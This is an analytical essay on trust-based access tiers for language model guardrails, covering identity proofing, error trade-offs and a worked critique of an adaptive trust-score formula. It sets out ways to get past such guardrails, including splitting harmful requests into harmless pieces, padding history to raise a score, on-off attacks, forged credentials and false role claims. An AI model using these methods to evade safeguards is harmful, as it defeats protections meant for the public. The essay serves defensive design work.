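# Security Risks of Trust-Based Access Tiers in Language Model Guardrails

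## How trust-based access tiers work and where they can fail

Trust-based access tiers set how much help a language model gives a user according to how much the provider trusts that user. More trusted users can reach more capable models, or get answers to requests that the same model refuses for everyone else. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both run such tiers for computer security work, and researchers have proposed them for biology. Trust usually depends on verified documents or certificates, and sometimes on the user's past behavior.

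A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems and report the weak points, might ask a language model to help find out whether an attacker could exploit a known flaw in the company's web server. A criminal who wants the company's customer records could send the same request, word for word. Security people call this a dual-use request because it serves both defenders and attackers. A filter that reads only the text, however sophisticated, must either help both people or refuse both, because nothing in the text distinguishes them.

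OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "Find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could be the first step of a repair or of a break-in. OpenAI concedes that restrictions meant to prevent harm have hindered good-faith work. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) calls turning away a legitimate request over-refusal and answering a harmful one under-refusal. Under-refusals do more damage than they seem to, because an attacker can split a plainly harmful question into a series of harmless-looking ones that each pass on their own.

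Asking users to explain their purpose does not help much, because a criminal can claim to be a penetration tester. Evidence that a user is legitimate has to come from outside the conversation and be hard to fake. Wybitul suggests identity checks, institutional affiliations and government certifications. Under that proposal, the system refuses grey-zone requests by default and opens each category of content to users who have passed the check required for it. In the paper's biology example, anyone can get basic knowledge, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certification. Wybitul estimates that even a crude version, which required verification for every query about pathogens, would add friction to only 0.85% of queries. This is still only a proposal, though, and the estimate does not address how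 many attackers the checks would stop.

### The path of one request

A guardrail is a mechanism around or inside a language model that determines whether the model answers a request, limits its answer or refuses. *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Hu, Dong and Huang, 2024) distinguishes static guardrails, which apply the same rules to everyone, from adaptive guardrails, which loosen or tighten the rules depending on the user. In the paper's example, a police officer needs information about how criminals work, but a static guardrail always refuses him, whatever his credentials. An adaptive guardrail gives each user an access tier, a level of permission that determines which models they can use and which requests the guardrail allows.

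Suppose the penetration tester wants a higher tier. She begins by stating her name, employer and line of work. NIST's *Glossary*, from the US standards agency whose terms much of the identity industry uses, defines a claimed identity as a set of personal attributes that nobody has yet validated or verified. False claims are easy to make, so a system that stopped here would admit anyone willing to lie.

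She supports the claim with credentials, which are evidence of who she is or what she is entitled to. Examples are a passport, a professional certificate, or an API key (a secret string that a program sends to show the service whose account it is using). The provider or a contractor then does identity proofing, a one-time check that the account belongs to a particular real person or organisation. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) divide identity proofing into three steps.

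1. Resolution collects enough evidence and personal details to single out one real person among everyone the service deals with.
2. Validation checks that the evidence is authentic and accurate, and compares the details with a source that can confirm them.
3. Verification checks that the applicant is the person to whom the authority issued the document, for instance by comparing a live photograph of her face with the one on her passport.

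The service then enrols the applicant by opening an account and binding to it whatever she will log in with, such as a password or a hardware key. If a forged document passes validation, the attacker gets an account under an invented name or someone else's. If the service fails to detect during resolution that an applicant has enrolled before, one person can hold many accounts that it counts as separate people.

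None of this establishes that she is a penetration tester. The NIST guidelines explicitly do not cover whether a person is suitable for a service or entitled to it. To confirm her profession, the provider needs a trusted third party, an outside body whose word about a user it accepts, such as her employer or a certification body. Hu and colleagues give the simple example of a university email address confirming an academic qualification.

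A week later she logs in. At each login or request, authentication checks that the user is the account holder. She passes by showing that she controls the account's password or key. Anyone else who controls it also passes, so a thief who steals her credential, or a colleague she lends it to, gets her access tier.

Some designs also compute a trust score from a user's credentials, behaviour or both, and compare it with a threshold to set the access tier. They measure behaviour using the interaction history, which is the record of the user's earlier messages and the model's replies. An attacker can behave well for months to earn a high score and then misuse the access it gives. An attacker who can alter the record can change the score without having behaved well.

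The last step is authorisation, the decision about what an authenticated user may do. The guardrail checks the content of her request against her tier, finds that the tier covers tests of known flaws, and lets the model answer. The criminal, on an ordinary account, gets a refusal or less than a full answer. Wybitul lists several responses between a full answer and a refusal: a message explaining which verification would unlock the category, an answer with closer logging and a safety review before it reaches the user, or an answer from a model that developers have steered away from the dangerous part.

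*Access Controls*, a short guide from the American research institute RAND, puts identification, authentication and authorisation in the same order. It also repeats two rules from OWASP, which publishes web security guidance: deny access by default, and check permission on every request. Checking every request matters because a provider may withdraw a tier while its holder is still logged in.

At that last decision, the guardrail has very little information besides the account and its tier. If someone used a forged passport to get the tier in March, nothing about their login in June looks wrong. An attacker who wants the higher tier may therefore not need to defeat the language model.

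### Two kinds of error

Every check on applicants can make two kinds of error. It can admit a malicious applicant, which is a false acceptance, or refuse an honest one, which is a false rejection. The false acceptance rate is the share of malicious applicants the check admits, and the false rejection rate is the share of honest applicants it refuses.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a tier, of whom 100 are malicious and 9,900 are honest. The provider can set the check at one of three levels of strictness.

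| Setting | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Malicious applicants admitted | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 30% | 1% | 30 | 99 |
| Middle | 10% | 5% | 10 | 495 |
| Strict | 2% | 15% | 2 | 1,485 |

Moving from the loose setting to the middle one keeps out 20 more malicious applicants and turns away 396 more honest ones, or about 20 honest applicants for each malicious one. Moving from middle to strict keeps out only 8 more malicious applicants and turns away 990 more honest ones, or about 124 for each. These ratios depend on the invented rates, but because honest applicants outnumber malicious ones 99 to 1, even a small rise in the false rejection rate affects many people. At the middle setting, the provider refuses 585 applicants, of whom 495 (85%) are honest, so a refusal is weak evidence that an applicant is malicious.

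The check ranks applicants by how convincing their evidence looks, and the provider has to set a threshold for passing. Moving that threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other, because some honest applicants have a worn card, a bad camera or a new surname that does not match their papers, while some malicious ones have excellent papers. Only better evidence, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart, can reduce both errors at once.

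Identity document checks can perform poorly in practice. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports a 2025 test by the US Department of Homeland Security, in which seven automated systems had to tell genuine driving licences and identity cards from fraudulent ones. One system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes. Adjusting the threshold of a single check trades one kind of error for the other, but a poor check can have high rates of both. Biometric Update also reports that results in an earlier round of the same programme varied with the state that issued the card and the phone that took the picture.

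Face matching is a stronger part of the process. NIST requires that software comparing an applicant's face with a document accept the wrong person at most once in 10,000 comparisons and reject the right person at most once in 100. The 1 in 10,000 limit applies to impostors who show their own faces. For presentations designed to fool the camera during remote checks, NIST allows an acceptance rate of up to just under 7%.

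These figures measure how often the systems accept forged documents, not how often malicious users get in. In the invented example, the system with the 13.8% rate would admit about 14 of the 100 malicious applicants only if all 100 brought forged documents. A criminal with a genuine passport passes the document and face checks even when both work correctly. A provider of access tiers needs to know how often it accepts people with malicious intent, which no test of document scanners measures. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for its security programme, says the company does not expect its identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse and relies on them in combination with other safeguards.

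### Where the tier takes effect

After assigning a tier, a provider has to enforce it somewhere. *Structured access* (2022), an early paper on releasing AI systems through controlled channels, distinguishes controls built into the system from controls on how people get access to it. A developer who doesn't want a model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or could vet users and turn away anyone who wants the model for that purpose. Providers can enforce access tiers in three places, and can use more than one.

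The first is the service around the model, the software that receives a request, looks up the account and decides which model the request may reach. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes giving vetted users access to a model with a dangerous capability through a separate, secured address, while everyone else gets a version without it. Wybitul grants that this resists attack well, since no prompt can extract knowledge that a model does not contain, but calls it impractical because a provider might have to maintain dozens of variants. That seems too pessimistic for a single field such as cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes one such variant, which OpenAI gave to its highest tiers in April 2026. However, this variant differed from the standard model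 partly in refusing less, so the standard model presumably kept much of the same knowledge and lacked the full protection Wybitul described.

Alternatively, a separate classifier can read requests or answers and sort them into categories. The system checks the user's tier only when the classifier detects a restricted category, so the great majority of requests go through without any check on the person. Providers can change a classifier without retraining the model, which makes this the most practical of Wybitul's options. However, providers usually keep the classifier small so that answers arrive quickly. This makes it less capable than the model, and an attacker may find wording that the model follows but the classifier misreads. Classifiers also block some harmless requests. Wybitul cites a rate of about 0.5% for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

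The remaining place is the model's own judgement of the conversation. Developers train models to refuse requests that look malicious, and a trained model responds to signs of legitimacy in the user's text without reliable information about who is writing. A developer could give the model the result of an identity check, but Wybitul expects this would make the system harder to inspect and modify than keeping the check outside the model.

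The failures listed earlier affect the three places differently. A stolen key defeats both the service's lookup and the classifier's, because both rely on the account. An invented job title typed into the chat should not affect either lookup but may still influence the model. Wybitul sketches a hybrid, so far untested, that would put knowledge of a field such as virology into a separate module inside the model. An outside mechanism would check the user's authorisation whenever the module became active. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid the check would also lose access to its knowledge.

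In practice the companies combine the three. OpenAI's February 2026 announcement describes refusal training, automated monitors and identity-based access together, and approval for a tier relaxes only some of them. In its Daybreak programme, OpenAI reduces refusals only when an approved user has the programme switched on for that request, and some safeguards apply even then. In Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, administrators on business plans assign access by role or workspace. The model or a classifier may still block work that an approved user's tier allows. A provider that sells its model through another company often cannot see who is using it or for what purpose. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI may limit its more permissive models on third-party platforms for that reason.

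## A guardrail that computes a trust score for each user

The arrangements described so far mostly depend on a one-time check. In a paper revised in June 2025, Hu and colleagues at the University of Liverpool present an adaptive guardrail that keeps recalculating trust as the user continues to use the model. The technical half of the design uses retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up stored text relevant to a request and adds it to the model's input. The operator can therefore change the information the guardrail uses without retraining anything.

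The trust score combines direct trust (DT), which comes from the user's interaction history, with authority-verified trust (AT), which comes from what a trusted third party confirms about the user. Working through the simple arithmetic by hand reveals several properties that matter for security.

### Direct trust: counting good and bad interactions

The formula for direct trust is

DT = (a + IC × w + 1) / (a + b × n + 2)

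Here, a is the number of good interactions the user has had and b is the number of bad ones. The multiplier n increases the weight of each bad interaction, so one bad request with n at 5 counts as much as five with n at 1. IC is an additional term and w is its weight. Their product appears only in the numerator, so a user with a clean record could score above 1 unless the operator keeps the product at or below 1. The examples below set the product to zero.

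Without IC, w and n, the formula is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that the next event will be a good one. The 1 and the 2 represent having no initial opinion of a user. They give a newcomer a score of 1/2 and prevent a single interaction from pushing the score to 0 or 1.

| Good interactions (a) | Bad interactions (b) | Penalty (n) | DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | any | 0.50 |
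| 3 | 0 | any | 0.80 |
| 18 | 0 | any | 0.95 |
| 18 | 2 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 18 | 2 | 5 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 2 | 10 | 0.48 |

Three harmless messages raise a newcomer's score from 0.50 to 0.80, and eighteen raise it to 0.95. The penalty for bad interactions lowers the score sharply, but DT stays at 0.5 or above as long as there are at least n times as many good interactions as bad ones. With n at 5, a user can send one bad request after every five harmless ones and never fall below 0.5.

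Time decay gives old interactions less weight than recent ones, and a sliding window limits the calculation to recent history. If the weight of an interaction halved every month, a user's eighteen good interactions would count as 4.5 after two months, and the user's DT would fall from 0.95 to about 0.85. Lowering the score of an idle account is sensible, since an account that has been idle for a year may have changed hands. But bad interactions lose weight too, which helps an attacker who waits and behaves well after each misuse (an on-off attack). An attacker who opens a new account instead (whitewashing) starts again at 0.50, slightly above the 0.48 in the last row of the table.

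DT also depends on who or what decides that an interaction was good. If a classifier decides, its mistakes carry over into the score. In the splitting attack described earlier, each piece that passes as harmless gets an answer and also counts towards a, so the attacker's trust score rises during the attack.

### Authority-verified trust: who vouches, and for what

Within AT, a normalised rating puts ratings from different authorities on a common scale, so that a generous authority doesn't automatically produce more trusted users than a strict one. Area relevance measures how closely the user's verified field matches the subject of the request. A hospital's endorsement of a pharmacist should count when she asks about drug interactions, but very little when she asks about malware.

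The same person can therefore have a high AT for one question and a low AT for the next. This improves on a single access tier for everything and is probably the best idea in the paper. A thief who takes over the pharmacist's account gets only a pharmacist's access, provided the guardrail classifies the subject of each question correctly.

Authorities also have a rank. Rank adjusts AT, and it also helps determine whether the guardrail uses AT or DT at all when it combines the two.

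### Combining the two

The composite score is a weighted average:

T = η × AT + (1 − η) × DT

The weight η (eta) runs from 0, where only behaviour counts, to 1, where only the credential counts. Hu and colleagues set it in one of three ways.

- If the authority has the top rank, η is 1.
- If the authority ranks lower and the user's average DT is at least a threshold δ, then η = θ + (1 − θ) / (1 + e^(−I × (DT − δ))).
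- If the average DT is below δ, or the authority has a low rank, η is 0.

The middle case is an S-shaped curve that rises with direct trust. The constant θ is the curve's floor, I controls its steepness, and δ is both its midpoint and the cut-off.

A user with a low-ranked authority and a good record meets the conditions for both the second and third cases. This section follows the cautious reading, in which the third applies. The test that selects the case uses average DT, while the curve uses current DT, and the two can differ a good deal for a user whose behaviour has just changed.

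The paper's text gives no values for the constants, so this example uses illustrative values of θ = 0.4, I = 10 and δ = 0.5. The user's credential from a mid-ranked authority gives her an AT of 0.85, and for simplicity her average DT equals her current DT.

| DT | η | T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.745 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |

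In the row for 0.80, the exponent is −10 × 0.3, or −3, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. Dividing 0.6 by 1.05 gives about 0.57, and adding the floor of 0.4 gives an η of about 0.97. The composite is 0.97 × 0.85 + 0.03 × 0.80, which is about 0.85.

When DT falls from 0.50 to 0.49, the composite drops by about a quarter of the whole scale. Because 0.49 is below δ, η becomes 0, the credential stops counting and the composite equals DT alone. If the curve still applied at 0.49, η would be about 0.69 and T about 0.74, hardly different from the row above. The drop at the threshold is (1 + θ)/2 × (AT − δ), here 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245, so it is larger for people with better credentials.

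One argument for such a cliff is that somebody who has started to misuse a verified account should lose the benefit of verification quickly, and a gentle slope would leave them with most of their access for a while. But the cliff hurts honest users near the edge. With n at 5, a user with ten good interactions and two that a classifier marked as bad has a DT of exactly 0.50. A third bad mark takes it to 0.41. If her average also falls below δ, her composite drops from 0.745 to 0.41 because of one interaction, which the classifier may have got wrong. An attacker who knows or guesses where the cliff is can also keep the ratio of good to bad interactions just above it and lose little.

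Because the case test uses the average DT, a sudden fall in DT doesn't immediately stop the credential from counting, which isn't always what a defender would want. Suppose the user's DT has averaged 0.70 and has just fallen to 0.45. The average still passes the test, so the guardrail applies the curve to the current figure, giving an η of about 0.63 and a composite of about 0.70. The credential still counts towards her composite while her behaviour gets worse. After a long period of bad behaviour, she has to bring the average back up before the credential counts again.

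### What the weights imply

The paper illustrates the thresholds for T with a hazardous topic, using 0.8 and a stricter 0.95.

If a top-ranked credential sets η to 1, T equals AT whatever the user does. A user with eight bad interactions and no good ones has a DT of 0.10 with n at 1, but if a top-ranked authority gives her an AT of 0.85, her composite is also 0.85 and she passes the 0.8 threshold. Penalties don't change this, because they affect only DT. An attacker who steals or forges one credential therefore gains most from a top-ranked one, since later misuse won't lower the score.

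With a low-ranked authority, by contrast, T equals DT, so a weak credential gets no weight. But eighteen harmless messages with no bad ones give a DT of 0.95 before any time decay, and therefore a composite of 0.95. The mid-ranked user in the worked example reaches only about 0.85, even with perfect behaviour. On the formula alone, the user with weaker backing can therefore end up with the higher score. Because area relevance is part of AT, the match between the user's field and the subject also gets no weight.

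Between those extremes, good behaviour raises the weight of the credential more than it raises the score directly. This usefully prevents a long record of polite pharmacy questions from giving the pharmacist access to another field. For example, her AT for a question about malware might be 0.2. With a DT of 0.9, η is about 0.99 and her composite is about 0.21.

A drawback is that a user with a good credential needs little good behaviour to pass the threshold. In the worked example, a newcomer with the mid-ranked credential starts at 0.745, just under the 0.8 threshold. After one harmless message, her DT is 0.67 and her composite is about 0.83. A provider could require a longer history by changing the constants, for example by raising δ to 0.8, but an honest newcomer would then have to build a record before her certificate helped her.

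### What the tests measured

Hu and colleagues tested the guardrail with 520 harmful prompts, 3,000 safe ones and synthetic user profiles. For users with high trust, it allowed 97.53% of sensitive questions inside their verified field and 0.83% of those outside it. This gap shows that the guardrail can distinguish between fields and apply a different rule to each. The paper also ranks the design against other guardrails, but these all date from June 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is now mostly of historical interest.

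Each synthetic profile stated the user's standing, and the experiment measured whether the guardrail acted on it correctly, so neither figure is a false acceptance rate. A malicious user with a convincing profile would presumably get the same 97.53%.

An ablation tested the components of AT by removing them one at a time. The full system applied looser rules (relaxed handling) in 61.11% of cases, compared with 82.78% without the normalised rating and 78.33% without area relevance. This is good evidence that both components limit relaxed handling, the rating slightly more, and it indicates what an attacker would want to influence. If a corrupt or careless authority inflates its ratings, or if someone assigns the wrong field to an account, the guardrail may behave more like the looser versions in the ablation.

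The paper also claims that the design resists falsified credentials, but its only evidence is one simulated attempt to get round the guardrail, in which a user with low authority mixed safe questions with sensitive ones. The simulation tested whether such a user could hide sensitive questions among safe ones, which is worth testing, but it did not involve a forged credential. The attack was also fairly clumsy, because asking sensitive questions while building a record damages the record. A patient attacker would avoid this by sending the eighteen harmless messages before asking anything sensitive.

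If the upstream check accepts a forged credential, AT takes the same value as it would for an honest holder. In the worked example, a forged mid-ranked certificate would put an attacker at 0.83 after one harmless message, and a forged top-ranked one would need no messages. Any resistance to forgery must come from the check itself, and document checks of the kind in the Homeland Security test accept a fair share of fakes. A proper experiment would submit forged credentials of each rank, measure how many the system accepted, and count how many sensitive answers each attacker received before losing access.

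Later work on role-based models has tested users who lie about their standing. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes models that adjust their answers to an employee's position. It added 100 samples to the training set and 100 to the test set in which the request opened with a false claim of rank, an inserted job title or an order to ignore policy, then compared a model trained on such samples with one that was not. *Contextual Candour* (2026), which covers models that disclose more or less of a document depending on the reader's role, reports that its trained model resisted false claims of role better than the baselines did. The same training produced different levels of resistance in different underlying models, which the paper attributes to how robustly each follows instructions. Both papers tested lies typed into a chat,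 not forged documents, but an equivalent test of the Liverpool guardrail would be easy to run.

### The proposed defences

Hu and colleagues also propose safeguards outside the composite score, which protect against false credentials better than the score does. The most original is periodic re-verification, in which the system checks the user's credentials again after every ten high-risk interactions.

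This limits what a thief can do with a stolen account. A thief who can't pass the new check gets at most ten high-risk answers, and fewer if the real holder has already used some of the allowance. Repeating the check also catches changes that a single check misses, such as a researcher who still has a university email address months after leaving. Every tier that relies on employment or enrolment has this problem, and the obvious remedy is to ask the third party again.

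Repeating a check helps much less against forgery, because the attacker presents the same document to the same software, and whatever fooled it the first time will probably fool it again. Two checks that each miss one forgery in ten would together miss only one in a hundred if their errors were independent, but here they probably aren't. The second check has to use different evidence to add much, such as confirmation directly from the supposed issuer. The counter also changes only when the system recognises an interaction as high-risk, so the splitting attack evades it, as it evades the score.

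The defence would interrupt honest specialists. Someone who asks sixty high-risk questions in a working day would go through six checks. Wybitul puts the one-time cost of an established identity service at under $2 per user. That is trivial for a single check, but it could come to nearly $12 a day for this person if every check repeated the full procedure. A lighter check, such as a query to the employer's records, would cost less and would probably catch most of the people who had left their jobs.

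The second safeguard is a heavier penalty, which corresponds to a larger n. It is easy to add, and raising n from 5 to 10 means an attacker needs ten harmless interactions for each bad one to keep DT at 0.5. However, harmless messages take almost no effort to produce, particularly for a program, and an honest user also receives the higher penalty when the classifier misreads her requests. The penalty has no effect on a top-ranked user, because her DT has no weight. A provider could easily close this last gap by letting a sufficiently bad record override any credential.

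The paper requires a person to authorise access to catastrophic topics, so no combination of credentials and behaviour can grant access automatically. This is the strongest of the three safeguards, but it scales worst. Its effectiveness depends on the quality of the reviewer's information, and it works only when the system recognises the topic.

*BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions on when models should refuse requests about biology, makes a similar distinction. It recommends that developers remove one class of dangerous content from the training data and have models refuse it to everyone except researchers testing whether the removal worked. A second class would be open to verified scientists under their institutions' oversight, though even they would face restrictions on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. A supervisor or committee can know about the scientist's project as well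 as the scientist, and a trust score leaves the project out.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes that the provider first write a policy on which uses qualify for a model with dangerous capabilities. The provider could then ask applicants to submit a statement of intended use for review. Universities already do this with dual-use research, where scientists send their protocols to a committee for approval. Applicants can lie, but the statement still gives the reviewer something to compare with their later requests, which a general trust score does not. If someone approved to study one bacterium asks mainly about another, the reviewer can see that they have departed from their plan, even if their record is good.

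### Should behaviour count at all?

Later papers discuss the general approach more than this formula. *ControlNET* (2025), which proposes a firewall for models that answer from a store of documents, describes an "Adaptive Guardrail" that is apparently the Liverpool design. In its description, the guardrail first identifies potentially harmful requests and then deals with unsuitable content in the response. *ControlNET* criticizes guardrails in general for often failing to control systems in which people with different roles share the same model. This criticism bears directly on a design built around differences between users, but it is a remark in a literature review, not a test result.

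Wybitul has a more basic objection to safety systems that infer the context of a request from the chat history, which is that the user wrote the history and can easily fabricate it. This applies most directly to guardrails like *PSG-Agent* (2025), which uses a language model to fill in a profile of the user from the available chat history. An attacker can fabricate the profile if it comes only from what the user has typed. *PSG-Agent* uses the profile to score the risk of each request from 0 to 100, then allows the request, allows it with safeguards, refuses with an alternative or refuses outright.

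DT is less exposed than that, since it counts how interactions turned out and ignores what the user says about herself. But an attacker still chooses what to send and can ask eighteen harmless questions as easily as anyone else, so a record of such questions doesn't show that a user is trustworthy.

There is a good argument for considering users' behaviour, though, because credentials are weak evidence of intent. *BioTIER* lists the difficulty of verifying intent, and not only identity, among the obstacles to tiered access in biology, along with shared credentials and spoofing. If a real virologist with a real certificate wants to do harm, her behaviour after approval is the only evidence the provider is likely to get. A system that ignores it can't respond when she starts asking for things her work doesn't explain.

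These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because bad behaviour is better evidence about a user than good behaviour. Good behaviour is easy to fake, but nobody fakes bad behaviour to gain access, so a run of plainly harmful requests is real evidence (subject to classifier errors, and to someone else having taken over the account). Behaviour should therefore be able to reduce a user's access but not to raise it above what the credentials support. Wybitul's proposal leans this way, since his list of possible responses includes graduated restrictions for users who repeatedly break the rules but no higher tier as a reward for a clean record.

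The Liverpool formula could move in the same direction while keeping both of its components. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how trust and permissions diverge in software agents built on language models, multiplies its trust factors and divides by risk. Its factors are different, and include where an agent's information came from and whether its answers stay consistent when someone rewords the question. But multiplying means that one very low factor pulls down the whole result, while a weighted average can stay high. The table below applies a plain product, AT × DT, to users like those in the worked example.

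| User | AT | DT | Weighted average (T) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked credential, bad record | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Mid-ranked credential, newcomer | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.745 | 0.43 |
| Mid-ranked credential, just under the cut-off | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Low-ranked credential, eighteen harmless messages | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 |

The product removes the cliff, stops a top-ranked credential from excusing a bad record, and prevents a weakly backed user from earning top scores by being polite. But the honest newcomer falls to 0.43 and has to send harmless messages until her record catches up with her certificate, which again gives users a reason to pad their histories. Starting every verified user at the level her credentials support, and then only subtracting for misuse, would avoid this. It would also make the Liverpool system rely more on its credential check,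 which nobody has tested with a forgery.

Keeping a behavioural record can harm honest users, and Wybitul warns that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. His design needs only a verification result and a log, whereas a trust score needs enough of each person's history to recalculate it. Users will reasonably want to see and dispute the bad marks in that history. Credentials can also be unfair, since some certificates don't exist in every country. Wybitul suggests that providers approve applicants who can't get them by hand for now. Under the Liverpool formula, a researcher in that position might have only a low-ranked authority to vouch for her, and her score would then depend entirely on her record with the model.

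## Raising a trust score through past behaviour

Online marketplaces had to judge strangers by their records long before language model providers did. eBay buyers usually pay unknown sellers before the goods arrive, and going to court over a small purchase can cost more than the purchase. Auction sites therefore publish ratings of each seller's earlier sales. A reputation system like this predicts how a participant will behave from past behaviour. The direct trust half of the Liverpool guardrail works the same way, so known attacks on marketplace ratings are a good guide to how it might fail.

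Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly by rating each other and partly through honest sales. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through at the last moment. Jøsang and Ismail conclude that a reputation is an asset, which its owner can cash in through one large fraud.

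### The beta reputation system

Their own system starts from the idea that each seller has some probability p of dealing honestly, which nobody else knows. Before the first sale, the system treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After a good acts and b bad ones, the likelihood of each value is proportional to p^a × (1 − p)^b. The resulting curve is a beta distribution, and its average, or expected value, is

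(a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

Seven good acts and one bad act give a trust score of 8/10, or 0.80. The Liverpool formula uses the same fraction but applies a penalty n to bad acts and adds a term for consistency.

The average doesn't show how much evidence there is. Three good acts with no bad ones give 0.80, and so do 79 good acts with 19 bad ones. The seller with 98 sales almost certainly has a p close to 0.80, while the seller with three could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1. A guardrail that compares the average with a threshold of 0.8 admits both. A more cautious guardrail could use the low end of the curve, for example the value that p exceeds with 95% probability. A newcomer would then start at 0.05 and need 13 good acts to reach 0.8, instead of three.

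Because people change, Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. Each time new feedback arrives, the system multiplies the old totals by λ before adding it. Old feedback therefore keeps its full weight when λ is 1 and is discarded when λ is 0. In one of their examples, a seller receives 25 good ratings and then 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the score falls to a newcomer's 0.50 only after all 25 bad ratings. With λ at 0.9, it falls below 0.50 after seven.

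Forgetting also limits how high a score can go. With λ at 0.9, the discounted total of good acts never rises above ten, however many there are, so the score can't exceed 11/12, or about 0.92.

Estimating trust from past behaviour assumes that a participant's behaviour follows a stable pattern. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) call the beta approach a static model because it represents each participant by a single probability that doesn't change over time. Someone who behaves well only to cheat later has no such fixed probability. The forgetting factor, which gives older behaviour less weight, lets the system lower that person's score faster once they start cheating, but it also lets them rebuild their score faster afterwards.

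### Spending a good record

Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, analysed the on-off attack using a con-man who behaves well until his score reaches a target T, cheats once, and repeats the cycle. They proved that in beta-type models each bad act takes T / (1 − T) good acts to repair, which is 4 for a target of 0.8 and 19 for a target of 0.95. This number stays the same however often he cheats, so he can continue indefinitely, and he doesn't need to know the system's settings.

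In the Liverpool formula, the number of harmless messages needed to offset a bad one is proportional to n. When n is 5, a user who has sent one bad message needs 20 harmless ones to reach a trust score of 0.8 and 95 to reach 0.95. A marketplace seller would have to ship twenty parcels to make twenty honest sales, whereas a user can send harmless messages with almost no effort or expense.

An attacker can also exploit value imbalance by earning a reputation through trivial acts and then using it to commit a serious one. On an auction site, a seller could honestly sell dozens of phone cases and then take the money for a car that doesn't exist. With a trust-based guardrail, a user could ask for recipes and cover letters for a month and then ask for malware.

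*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) tested this and other attacks in a simulated marketplace. Each run had 100 buyers, 250 honest sellers, 250 sellers who cheated at random half the time, and 250 who followed the attack under test. Buyers took 14 days to discover that a seller had cheated them, but they always reported it truthfully, which helped the reputation system. The table gives the attackers' average profit against the beta system over the last 500 of 1,000 days.

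| Attack | What the attacker does | Profit, as % of an honest seller's |
|---|---|---|
| Random cheating | Cheats on half of all sales | 62.9 |
| Reputation lag | Is honest for 45 days, cheats for 15, then opens new accounts | 59.2 |
| Value imbalance | Is honest on small sales and cheats on large ones | 126.2 |
| Re-entry | Cheats from the start, then opens a new account | 229.0 |
| Several attacks at once | Runs different attacks from different accounts | 288.3 |

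A figure above 100% means that cheating pays better than honesty. The random cheaters did badly. Earlier researchers had typically tested their systems against cheaters of this kind, which made the systems look safer than they were. The successful attackers used simple settings that Kerr and Cohen had not tried to optimise.

These profits don't carry over directly to language models. The reputation lag attack failed because buyers had already found sellers they trusted and preferred them to newcomers. Users of a guardrail don't compete in this way, and everyone above the threshold gets an answer, so a guardrail is unlikely to have the same protection. The re-entry figure also depends partly on the market, since those cheaters advertised every product, including ones they couldn't supply, and made it harder for buyers to find honest sellers. Value imbalance probably carries over best, because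 it only requires a score that counts trivial and serious acts equally.

Re-entry is a form of whitewashing, a term that Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, use for any escape from the consequences of misuse by repairing a reputation. They consider systems that count only bad acts especially vulnerable, because a new account looks as good as one with years of honest use.

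If each verified user starts at the level her credentials support and only loses trust for misuse, a user who has lost her tier could try to regain it by opening a new account with the same credentials. The design is safe only if the provider recognises her, so it depends on the resolution step of identity proofing.

### Why newcomers have to bear a cost

An alternative is to welcome newcomers and punish those who misbehave. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, used game theory to work out when this can succeed. In their model, many players meet in random pairs, round after round, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim gets −1. Some players leave after every round and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the whole history attached to a name.

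When names are permanent, everyone can cooperate with newcomers and punish a cheat by cheating her once in the next round. Cheating gains a player 1, since she gets 2 instead of 1. Accepting the punishment then loses her 2, since she gets −1 instead of 1. Cheating therefore gains her nothing on average if she has at least an even chance of still being in the game for the next round.

If players can change names at will, a player who cheats can take her payoff of 2, discard her name and come back as a newcomer whom everyone treats well. To prevent this, established players can treat newcomers badly at first, which Friedman and Resnick call paying dues. If a newcomer has to accept −1 in her first round, the cheater loses as much by taking a new name as she would have lost from the punishment, so changing names no longer helps her.

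In theory, players could avoid dues if everyone stopped cooperating permanently as soon as anyone cheated. This threat would deter cheating, but a single malicious player, or one who hit the wrong key, would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick proved that when names are free and a small share of players are malicious or make mistakes, no equilibrium achieves substantially more cooperation than the one with dues. Disadvantaging newcomers, including honest ones, is therefore unavoidable.

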